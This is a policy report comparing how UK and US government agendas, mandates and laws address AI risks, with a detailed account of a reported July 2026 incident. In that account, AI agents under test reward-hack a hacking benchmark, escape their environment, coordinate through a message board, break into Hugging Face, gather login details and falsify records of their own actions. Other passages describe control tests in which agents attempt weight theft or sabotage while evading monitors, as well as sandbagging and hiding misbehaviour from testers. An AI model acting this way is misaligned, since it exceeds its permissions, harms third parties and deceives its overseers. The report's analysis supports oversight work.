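METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because the models lacked the skills to cause a catastrophe. It therefore matters whether governments have told anyone to study how systems might misbehave once they have those skills. Research agendas, official mandates and laws give part of the answer, because they record which risks officials named in public and which they assigned someone to study.

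### The rules

The comparison sorts each risk by the source of the harm. A hostile user uses a working AI system to do harm. An attacker tampers with a system, steals it, or builds one with hidden faults for others to use. A system's own action is a harmful one that nobody told it to take. Accidents and social disruption include malfunctions and the side effects of ordinary use, such as patients trusting a chatbot more than their doctor.

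The ratings show how far public work on each risk had got by early December 2026.

| Rating | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Named | An official document mentions the risk |
| Task | A named body has to test or study the risk, or write a method for doing so, in terms definite enough for an outsider to judge whether it has done so |
| Metric | Somebody has published the unit of measurement, such as the share of tasks solved |
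| Results | Somebody has published at least one measurement or finding |

An order to "prioritise research" on a risk counts only as naming the risk, because an agency could claim to have complied no matter what it did. An order to test two models within 180 days counts as a task. Results count no matter who published them, as long as the institution took part in the work. If a document covers several risks from the same source, the rating is based on the risk that got furthest.

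| Institution or document | Hostile user | Attacker or foreign-built system | System's own action | Accident or social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, agenda of May 2025 | Results | Results | Results | Results |
| US centre (CAISSI), current mandate | Results | Results | Not named, but results | Not named |
| NSM-25, US memorandum of October 2024 | Task | Task | Task | Named |
| NSPM-11, its replacement of June 2026 | Named | Task | Named | Task |
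| US Energy Department and its laboratories | Results | Task | Named | Named |
| DARPA's SABER and IARPA's TrojAI | Not named | Results | Not named | Not named, but results |
| US defence act for 2026 | Task | Task | Task | Task |

Attacks on AI systems are the only concern with at least a task in every row, partly because the rows include DARPA's SABER and IARPA's TrojAI, which were set up to study attacks. Published results on systems' own actions come only from the two testing institutes, and the American one produced them without a mandate that names the subject. Its study of cheating by AI systems began as an effort to keep test scores accurate. TrojAI's result on accidents was also a by-product, since it came from detectors that found false shortcuts in supposedly clean models.

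The memoranda and the defence act could hardly rate higher than "task", since presidents and legislators leave the measuring to agencies. The ratings also don't measure quality. The Energy Department has "results" on hostile users because of the Los Alamos biology trial with ten employees, the same rating as some British findings based on hundreds of runs.

Some risks fit two columns. UK AISI defines its work on autonomous systems as covering both misuse that escalates out of control and harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The table lists this work under the system's own action because most of the planned tests concern a model that evades its developer. It lists research on manipulation under social disruption, although a hostile user could also exploit a persuasive chatbot.

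### The British agenda, area by area

UK AISI published its agenda on 6 May 2025. As of late October 2026, the institute's publications list showed no successor, but it showed what research in each area had produced.

| Area of the 2025 agenda | Main source of harm | Example of what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Hostile user | Success rates in attacks on mock company networks |
| Dual-use science | Hostile user | Laboratory procedures written by models, compared with experts' work |
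| Criminal misuse | Hostile user | A way to measure how models help in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios |
| Safeguards | Hostile user, attacker | Hours needed to find a universal jailbreak |
| Autonomous systems | System's own action | Rates of unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
| Control | System's own action | A test of monitors meant to catch sabotage by coding agents |
| Alignment | System's own action | Theory and grants, which are hard to score |
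| Societal resilience | Social disruption | A survey of 177,000 tools that AI agents use |
| Human influence | Social disruption | Experiments on persuasion, published in *Science* |

Three of the nine areas deal mainly with what AI systems might do on their own, so the institute kept the subject after replacing "safety" with "security" in its name three months before the agenda came out.

The control research uses an idea from ordinary security, where a company might hire somebody to pose as a dishonest employee. The AI Security Institute gives an AI agent a legitimate job, such as writing code, and a secret side task, and checks whether the monitoring catches the side task. The institute planned four kinds of side task: stealing the model's weights, stealing other secrets, running an unauthorised copy inside the company, and sabotaging safety research. Because the testers order the misbehaviour,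 they don't have to wait for a model to misbehave by itself. The experiment measures whether the controls would hold if a model misbehaved, but doesn't estimate how likely a model is to do so.

To turn such an experiment into a safety case, a developer would have to defend three claims: that the testers brought out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the test to real use. The second claim could fail if, for example, a busy employee approves alerts without reading them. The agenda therefore includes plans to study real human reviewers, whom earlier research had mostly replaced with language models.

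The institute also listed three ways a model might hide bad behaviour from testers. It might misbehave very rarely, misbehave only after a date by which testing should have finished, or recognise the test and underperform on purpose. In December 2025 the institute published a trial of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

Progress is hardest to measure in alignment. The institute started with honesty because a dishonest system could hide its other flaws. The institute wants an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a system will have a certain property if its training has run to completion. Researchers would still have to show that real training gets close enough to completion.

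In debate, one method under study, AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. The agenda describes an obstacle called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest debater would need exponentially longer to find the flaw. If every extra step doubled the checking time, an argument with 30 extra steps would take about a billion times as long to refute. Until researchers solve this, a judge could reject an honest answer because nobody had time to defend it.

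In a companion document, the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* states that no known technical measures are reliable beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most jobs that require thinking. The team plans to split the problem into parts that mathematicians and computer scientists can work on separately. This gives researchers clear tasks, but solving half of the parts wouldn't make a system half as dangerous, so officials have no obvious score for tracking progress.

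The agenda also plans a trial of how much AI helps unskilled hackers and a test of whether AI systems can pass each other hidden messages, but no title in the list of publications refers to either. The work may be unfinished, secret or part of a publication whose title doesn't mention it. On social disruption, the agenda mentions unstable markets caused by many AI agents interacting, and harm to health from unreliable answers. The listed publications in this area are mostly about how people use AI, an earlier step than measuring those harms.

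UK AISI has published results even in dual-use science (chemistry and biology that could serve good or bad ends), the one area whose plan it withheld. Its 2025 trends report included graphs comparing the laboratory procedures that models write with those of PhD-level experts. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was effective, but that further training could undo the protection. The lack of a published plan is therefore weak evidence that no work was done. But without the plan, outsiders can't tell which tests the institute planned but never ran, or ran but never published.

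In an early 2026 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute described its models of risk from AI agents, including loss of control, as "far less developed than those in comparable domains like cybersecurity and chem-bio", and it was hiring a new team to close the gap. Because the institute had published tests for sabotage months earlier, the advertisement is good evidence that "results" in the table can stand for very different amounts of knowledge.

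On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider loss of control when strengthening the law on cyber security for hospitals, utilities and other essential services. In November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute also warned in the letter that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". The agenda does not give self-improvement its own heading in either its named risks or its list of planned tests.

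### What dropped out of the American mandate

The American centre's instructions have changed more than the British agenda. In October 2024 President Biden's memorandum NSM-25 made the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, responsible for unclassified tests in cyber security, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy, and in other areas where appropriate. The current mandate, as published by NIST, calls for a focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives the first three areas as examples, but no longer mentions system autonomy.

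These are only examples, so the centre could still test for autonomy, and it has published its work on cheating. But an official choosing between two projects can cite the mandate in support of the one on chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" gives the official another reason to prefer that project, because a harmful tendency that appears only outside tests is hard to demonstrate in one.

Several other parts of the mandate concern foreign competitors. The centre is to assess the capabilities of American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It is to look for weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. It is also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology, and to work with NIST to ensure American dominance of international standards. A testing centre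 can do all of this well, but staff assigned to this work are not available to test for misalignment.

### NSM-25 against NSPM-11

For a year the centre's mandate and NSM-25 both applied, and only NSM-25 mentioned autonomy. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 with his own memorandum, NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

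| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models before release | Test at least two within 180 days | No such test |
| Autonomous behaviour | Test whether models can do harm autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models | Prioritise research on steerability and controllability |
| Nuclear risk | Energy Department to test models and report every year | No such test |
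| Chemical and biological risk | Plan and pilot for classified tests | No such test |
| Attacks on AI systems | List the likeliest ways for foreign actors to disrupt the supply chain | Write common security practices and testing methods within 120 days |
| Reports | Yearly reports to the president, including on whether the testing methods are adequate | Security practices and testing methods go to White House officials for review |
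| Secret part | Classified annex | Classified annex due within 90 days |

The two documents differ in scope, so a topic's absence from the later one does not prove that the government stopped working on it. NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), covered both the models that companies sell to the public and the systems that security agencies use. NSPM-11 is almost entirely about the agencies' own systems, and it is not addressed to the commerce secretary, whose department runs the testing centre. The current public instructions for commercial models are mainly the centre's mandate and the executive order on cyber capability that Trump signed three days before NSPM-11.

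NSPM-11 requires security agencies' AI systems to be steerable and controllable, but in the published text, the same paragraph doesn't include either property in its list of what testing must assure. The list covers confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability (how well systems work together), so an agency could carry out every test on it without checking whether people can correct the system. The agencies may have added such a check to the testing methods they had to submit by 3 October. If so, the table's rating for NSPM-11 should rise from "named" to "task".

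The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. The range could be a good place to study how agents behave when given realistic freedom, but the memorandum doesn't specify what the agencies should test there.

NSM-25 was less thorough on loss of control than its list of subjects suggests. It told the centre to write guidance on preventing misuse and on measuring how models could help with chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, but not on measuring autonomy. The phrase "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" could also describe an agent released by a criminal, so the centre could have obeyed the order without testing what models do uninstructed. The shortest deadline for any of the tests was 120 days, which fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. The orders stayed formally in force for more than a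 year under Trump, although he had revoked the executive order behind them.

### The Energy Department

NSM-25 gave the Energy Department unusually detailed instructions. Its nuclear security agency, the NNSA, was to build a system for quickly testing models with both classified and unclassified material. The system would include automated tests, a way for specialists to question a model directly, and the technical and legal tools to move companies' models onto secure computers. The department was to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. It was also to test versions modified with extra training, because anyone who stole a model could modify it too.

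Each year the department was to tell the president what it had found, whether anything needed correcting, and whether its testing methods were good enough. NSM-25 did not require a public version of its assessment of the methods, which would have been especially useful to outsiders, who can't judge the nuclear tests for themselves.

Three bodies, including the Energy Department, had 210 days to write a plan for classified tests of AI's chemical and biological weapons risks. The plan had to include precautions so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. A secret laboratory studying how far AI could help make a pathogen more dangerous might look like a weapons programme to a foreign government. Testing AI for nuclear risks doesn't raise quite the same problem, because the United States openly has nuclear weapons but has renounced biological and chemical ones.

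NSPM-11 repeats none of these instructions. It directs the department to develop ways of using AI for national security through its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, and to help AI companies protect their models from theft and copying. That help may include joint red-team exercises. The nuclear testing has probably continued, since NIST reported in May 2026 that the TRAINS taskforce was still active, and the classified annex may contain new orders. But the public text of NSPM-11, unlike the 2024 memorandum it replaced, doesn't specify what the department must test or by when.

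The laboratories' own announcements, such as those of Los Alamos's risk group and Oak Ridge's AI security centre, show that they have people working on the subject. They don't fill this gap, because setting up a group doesn't commit a laboratory to running a particular test.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department evaluation programme, which would study risks including loss of control. The testing framework the government completed in August 2026 was still voluntary, so the bill's main requirement was not in force.

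### What Congress told the Pentagon to do

Congress has been more specific about future systems than either president. Senator Mike Rounds proposed a Pentagon committee on AGI in a bill in July 2025. Congress included the committee in the annual defence act that December under a vaguer name, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which also includes the second-ranking officers of most of the armed services. It must prepare a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI. It must also forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries might do with it, and assess how well humans can override AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls". Because of that assessment, the defence act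 has a "task" under systems' own actions, where NSPM-11 has only a name.

It is unclear whether the committee exists. The Pentagon had to establish it by 1 April 2026, but *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public document showing that it had done so by 30 June, and notes that the law doesn't require an announcement. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it may hold three or four meetings before its report is due on 31 January 2027. It has no staff or budget of its own, and its busy members might leave the work to subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle disagreements between the services. Senator Jim Banks asked the defence secretary in March for a briefing on the plans.

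The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, so the public should learn early in 2027 whether the committee has done any serious work on human override. The committee then continues until the end of 2027 with no further deadlines.

Another section of the act requires the Pentagon to assess the AI systems it already uses. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the assessment method isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments aren't due until January 2028. The requirement covers systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used only for research or testing. An experimental agent that 20 people use to run a sensitive network might therefore escape assessment, even though its failure could do more damage than the failure of an office assistant with 10,000 users.

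The act's security provisions are more conventional. One requires a framework to protect the Pentagon's AI against dishonest insiders, poisoned data and tampering. Another requires the NSA's AI centre to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, as Lawfare reported.

The Pentagon's leadership has prioritised speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth may not have meant alignment in the researchers' sense. If he did, the memo names misalignment as a risk to accept, but the ratings in the table don't show whether a document names a risk to accept it or to study it.

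### Institutes in other countries

Outside Britain and the United States, institutes have jointly published more about how to test than about which catastrophes to test for. The international network that governments set up in 2024 has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its name no longer includes "safety" either.

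The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's ability and keep proper records. The guidance builds on NIST's draft on automated benchmarks. It applies regardless of the source of harm, so the network has no row in the table. Common methods would help most with the third stage, the metric, because institutes that allow models different computing budgets get scores they can't compare.

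Three members published their own papers on questions the network had left open. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's instructions, its customer records and any tools the model can use. A model that is harmless by itself might reveal one customer's balance to another once it has access to the records. Testing the whole system also matters for misalignment, because what an agent can do without instruction depends on the access its operator has given it.

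To deal with limited money, time and access, the French institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators first establish who will use the result and which findings would change that person's next step. It also recommends starting with light tests and going further only if those show signs of a problem. This advice suits capability tests, because a model that fails an easy task is unlikely to manage a hard one. It is riskier for tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model with a rare or hidden fault could pass a light test.

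Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding details such as dangerous biological questions or working jailbreaks. By that standard, agencies could publish more about classified tests, such as the number of attempts.

The network's next guidance will focus on AI agents. Members ran a joint exercise on agents in 2025, covering fraud, cyber security and leaks of sensitive information. Of these subjects, leaks are the closest to unintended harm, though an attack can also cause a leak.

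### Money, staff and access

The published documents rarely show how much money goes to each risk. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives a total budget of £66 million a year without dividing it between misuse, control and alignment. Counting the areas in the agenda would be a poor way to estimate the split, because a single mock network or laboratory trial can cost more than a year of theoretical work.

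The Pentagon has had an office for the responsible use of AI since 2022. The office is allowed to employ ten people but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The GAO found that the department had 378 uses of AI on record that month, or 126 for each person in the office. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and decide how often its forum on responsible AI should meet.

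The testing institutes also depend on companies' cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that its access to unreleased models has come under threat. NSM-25 had the same weakness, since its order to test two models applied only if companies cooperated. If companies withdrew, tests for misalignment would suffer more than tests for misuse. Testers can measure a released model's hacking ability, at least in part, without the developer's help, but they need the developer's permission to examine how its own agents behave inside the company.

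## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the official response

Most of what the public knows about how AI agents behave inside the companies that build them comes from the companies' own disclosures. The most detailed disclosure covers an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which presents the findings of three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research.

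### How the intrusion happened

The trouble began in training two months earlier. OpenAI intended many of its agents to work alone and offline, but let them download software from a shared internal service. On 12 May an agent used that service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent used it to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity in late May. In early July heavy use by agents brought the service down, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally deleted the messages, and resumed testing.

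OpenAI next tested the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. It started tens of thousands of agents, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out how much the models could do.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 13–19 | Agents break into some of OpenAI's own research systems |
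| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

According to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

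An unreleased research model did most of this. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, estimates in a summary of the investigation that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another unreleased model, in a separate test, used access that earlier agents had left behind. The behaviour was therefore not limited to one model, though all three came from the same company and may share its training methods.

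### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within four hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the right answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. But after reading the benchmark's published paper, they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had obtained the answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions to copy. Either way, the attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method and would have accepted the answers they already had.

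Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. OpenAI says three other patterns contributed: agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. In one exchange, an agent paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

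There is good evidence that impossible tasks played a part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

However, agents that couldn't solve their tasks also kept working longer, which gave them more time to find the board. The incident alone can't show how much each cause mattered, because an unusually persistent model, impossible tasks, a shared service and missing safeguards were all present. Measuring the effect of each one requires controlled experiments like UK AISI's.

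In one experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The July behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what customers would see, but a better one to what can happen inside a company that tests its models with fewer protections.

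OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence, because the company improved its monitoring after the incident using what it had learned about this behaviour. The claim therefore doesn't show that the July version would have worked as well, and OpenAI was not running the monitors on these tests anyway.

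Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. Safety researchers have long predicted that capable systems would seek such resources, because these help with almost any goal. The incident is a real example of this behaviour, although the agents' goal was only a test score.

### Whether the agents were hiding anything

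In their written reasoning, many of the agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they joined in anyway. Anyone who read these records could have seen the misbehaviour, but OpenAI did not discover the attack until nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. Better monitoring would help in a case like this, but it might not help with a model that kept its aims out of its reasoning. The incident provides little evidence about whether such models exist.

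The agents came closest to concealment when they researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small-scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but such false records can also mislead an investigator.

The outside investigation had limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". The agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the break-in at OpenAI itself and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but gave it free use of its models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that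 nothing important to the conclusions was redacted except where the report notes this.

METR also acknowledges that worry about deterring other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A body with a legal right to the records wouldn't need an invitation, so it wouldn't face that pressure.

### What other developers disclosed

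According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Anthropic found four such break-ins in the transcript search described earlier.

Later disclosures were more varied. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes a case from 18 July in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. OpenAI found that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but saw no sign of a compromise. Transluce, a research laboratory, reported failed attempts to hack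 the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though the methods resembled those of agents it had traced to the company.

These cases show that OpenAI's case was not unique, but they don't establish how often such incidents happen. If incidents as serious as the one at Hugging Face happened independently and at a steady rate, seeing exactly one in a summer would be compatible with a long-run average from one in 40 summers to more than five a summer. The 700 agents don't make the estimate more precise, because they influenced one another and so count as one incident.

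Companies found more misbehaviour partly because they started looking, and some of the events came before July, so the wave of disclosures is not evidence that misbehaviour suddenly became more common. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer. Those figures reflect how much the companies might have missed and are not a count. A count would also need a rule on whether a false tip to the police belongs in the same category as an attack on a company.

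### The October guidance

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA supplied such a rule in October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight set by their operator. The limits may be explicit or implicit, so an act can count even if the operator never specifically forbade it.

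"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. According to a footnote, actions count as instructed if they result from a backdoor that an attacker planted in the model or from instructions an attacker hid in text the agent reads. For example, if an agent that processes invoices sends a customer list to a stranger because it expects this to speed up a payment, that is a control incident. It would be an attack if the stranger had hidden a command in an invoice.

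The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the incident, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as the table shows.

| Event | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test break into another company without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
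| A hidden command on a web page makes an agent leak files | No | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model to attack a hospital's network | No | Yes |

The distinction is useful for finding causes but hard to apply in the first hours. Hugging Face could see that somebody was attacking its servers, but finding out that nobody had ordered the attack required access to OpenAI's records. The "GO" message is also hard to classify. It came from another of OpenAI's agents, which was neither the operator nor an adversary in the usual sense, so the attack that followed still seems to count as uninstructed.

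A control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The unauthorised internet access in May, six weeks before the attack, could therefore have qualified if it was significant enough. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. NSA's press release describes control incidents less precisely, as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only the press release might conclude that an escape with no outside victim didn't count.

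The definition covers actions, so it does not define misalignment. A misaligned model that gave subtly biased advice within its permissions might never cause a control incident, and vague instructions could lead an aligned model to exceed an implicit limit.

The agencies sort ten practices into five stages. Set beside OpenAI's account, most of them correspond to something that went wrong in July.

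| Stage | Practices | OpenAI's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach; get staff ready | Agents could communicate through a shared service |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors | Monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running on the tests |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; shut down the activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests eight days after the break-in started |
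| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting | Testing resumed after the outage before leaders understood what had happened |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify government; inform the public | Hugging Face went to the FBI before OpenAI knew of its own role |

The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, to limit communication between agents, and to run drills. Johnson highlights their warning against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that this had become normal practice because companies have too much data for people to read. A person can still investigate the most serious alerts, but only if the AI monitor raises them.

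The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Some critics want companies to use established cyber security firms instead of small research groups such as METR and Redwood. A company probably needs both for an event like July's. An incident-response firm can establish which servers an intruder reached, but it takes knowledge of how models behave to explain why an agent treated another agent's message as permission.

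OpenAI had already adopted similar measures. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What was new and what was renamed

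The US government had discussed much of this before anyone knew about the incident. On 14 May 2026, two days after the first agent left its note, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides by NIST's Raunak and Cihon, distinguished attacks in which AI is "the object" from incidents in which it is "the subject". The second group included reward hacking, which OpenAI later named as a main cause of the incident. NIST already planned recommendations on misuse and malfunction.

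NIST's agenda also covered incident reporting, which the Frontier Model Forum described in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) as a formal notification to a designated government body. The agenda lists a Hugging Face speaker on a panel about who should do what when AI agents are involved in an incident. The cyber agencies of five countries, including the NSA and CISA, had also written guidance on adopting AI agents safely, which Australia's agency, ASD's ACSC, published.

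Some of what followed was relabelling. NIST's report on the workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, November 2026), replaced "AI" with "SI" in its title and covered harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The May slides had used only "misuse" and "malfunction" for this group of incidents, but their examples already included unintended behaviour. The report does not update NIST's main cyber incident guidelines or clarify the responsibilities of developers and users, and leaves both to future work.

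The October definition did change how the agencies classify incidents, however. In May, NIST's working category combined criminal use of models with model malfunctions, and an incident had to cause harm to count. By October, the agencies had a separate category for actions that agents take without instruction, and a breach of control counted even if it harmed nobody. This lets a company record a warning sign before it becomes an attack. The definition also brought the NSA and CISA, which mainly defend against adversaries, into writing guidance on a danger that can arise without one.

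The incident probably influenced the guidance's timing and its focus on testing. The agencies published it just over twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the introduction refers to incidents of this kind. But NIST had already planned guidance on malfunctions, so the incident does not fully explain why American agencies took up the subject. All ten practices are voluntary, so the guidance did not create a duty to report.

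The claim is weaker still for Britain, where UK AISI had been working on loss of control since at least 2024. The change in 2026 was that politicians discussed the risk more prominently. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, set out plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. If the compact included a common definition of an incident, researchers could begin to compare how often control fails at different companies, which voluntary disclosures don't allow.

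## Does a security framing draw attention away from misalignment?

When the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, critics warned that it would neglect AI systems that cause harm without anyone intending it. In November 2026, its directors warned the prime minister that current safety techniques might not work on much more capable systems. The American testing centre also dropped "safety" from its name, and its mandate no longer mentions the autonomy of AI systems.

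People who have studied the effect of a security framing give at least four answers. Some think it narrows attention to hostile users, and others think hostile users should come first anyway. A third group thinks the framing can help officials take misalignment seriously. A fourth complains that everyone involved is overlooking ordinary unreliability.

### Harms with a culprit

In English, "safety" means preventing harm in general, while "security" means protection against someone who intends harm. On the day of the British announcement, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, warned in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the renamed institute might limit itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator". It compared this to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring the aeroplane's condition.

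The theory of securitisation, from international relations, gives a reason to expect a security framing to draw attention away from misalignment. Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes this process, drawing on the scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Somebody with authority tells people that a danger threatens the survival of something they value, such as the nation. If they accept this, whether or not the danger is real, the government can take steps that people would not normally tolerate, such as acting in secret.

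A catastrophic risk is easier to explain when it involves an enemy. Agencies can name an adversary, estimate its skills and try to deter it, but they can't deter a training error. The American mandate's preference for "demonstrable" risks also draws attention away from misalignment, because unintended aims are hard to demonstrate.

The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that great powers may cooperate against threats to all of humanity when they see humanity as the thing to protect, but put national power first when each sees its own nation that way. He considered this the main reason that the twentieth century's attempts to deal with such threats failed. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies the argument to "Situational Awareness", an essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner presents AI as a contest between the free world and rivals such as China. On this view, a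 national security framing both distracts people from misalignment and makes it more likely, because countries in a race have less time to check their systems. Some American officials have wanted such a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

The best reply comes from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves, who found two kinds of security language when they analysed 25 American texts.

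| | Threat-based | Risk-based |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm, usually from a named enemy | Conditions that could lead to harm, often with no enemy |
| What the speaker proposes | Defence against the threat | Better management and resilience |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and exceptional powers | Precautions and safety margins |

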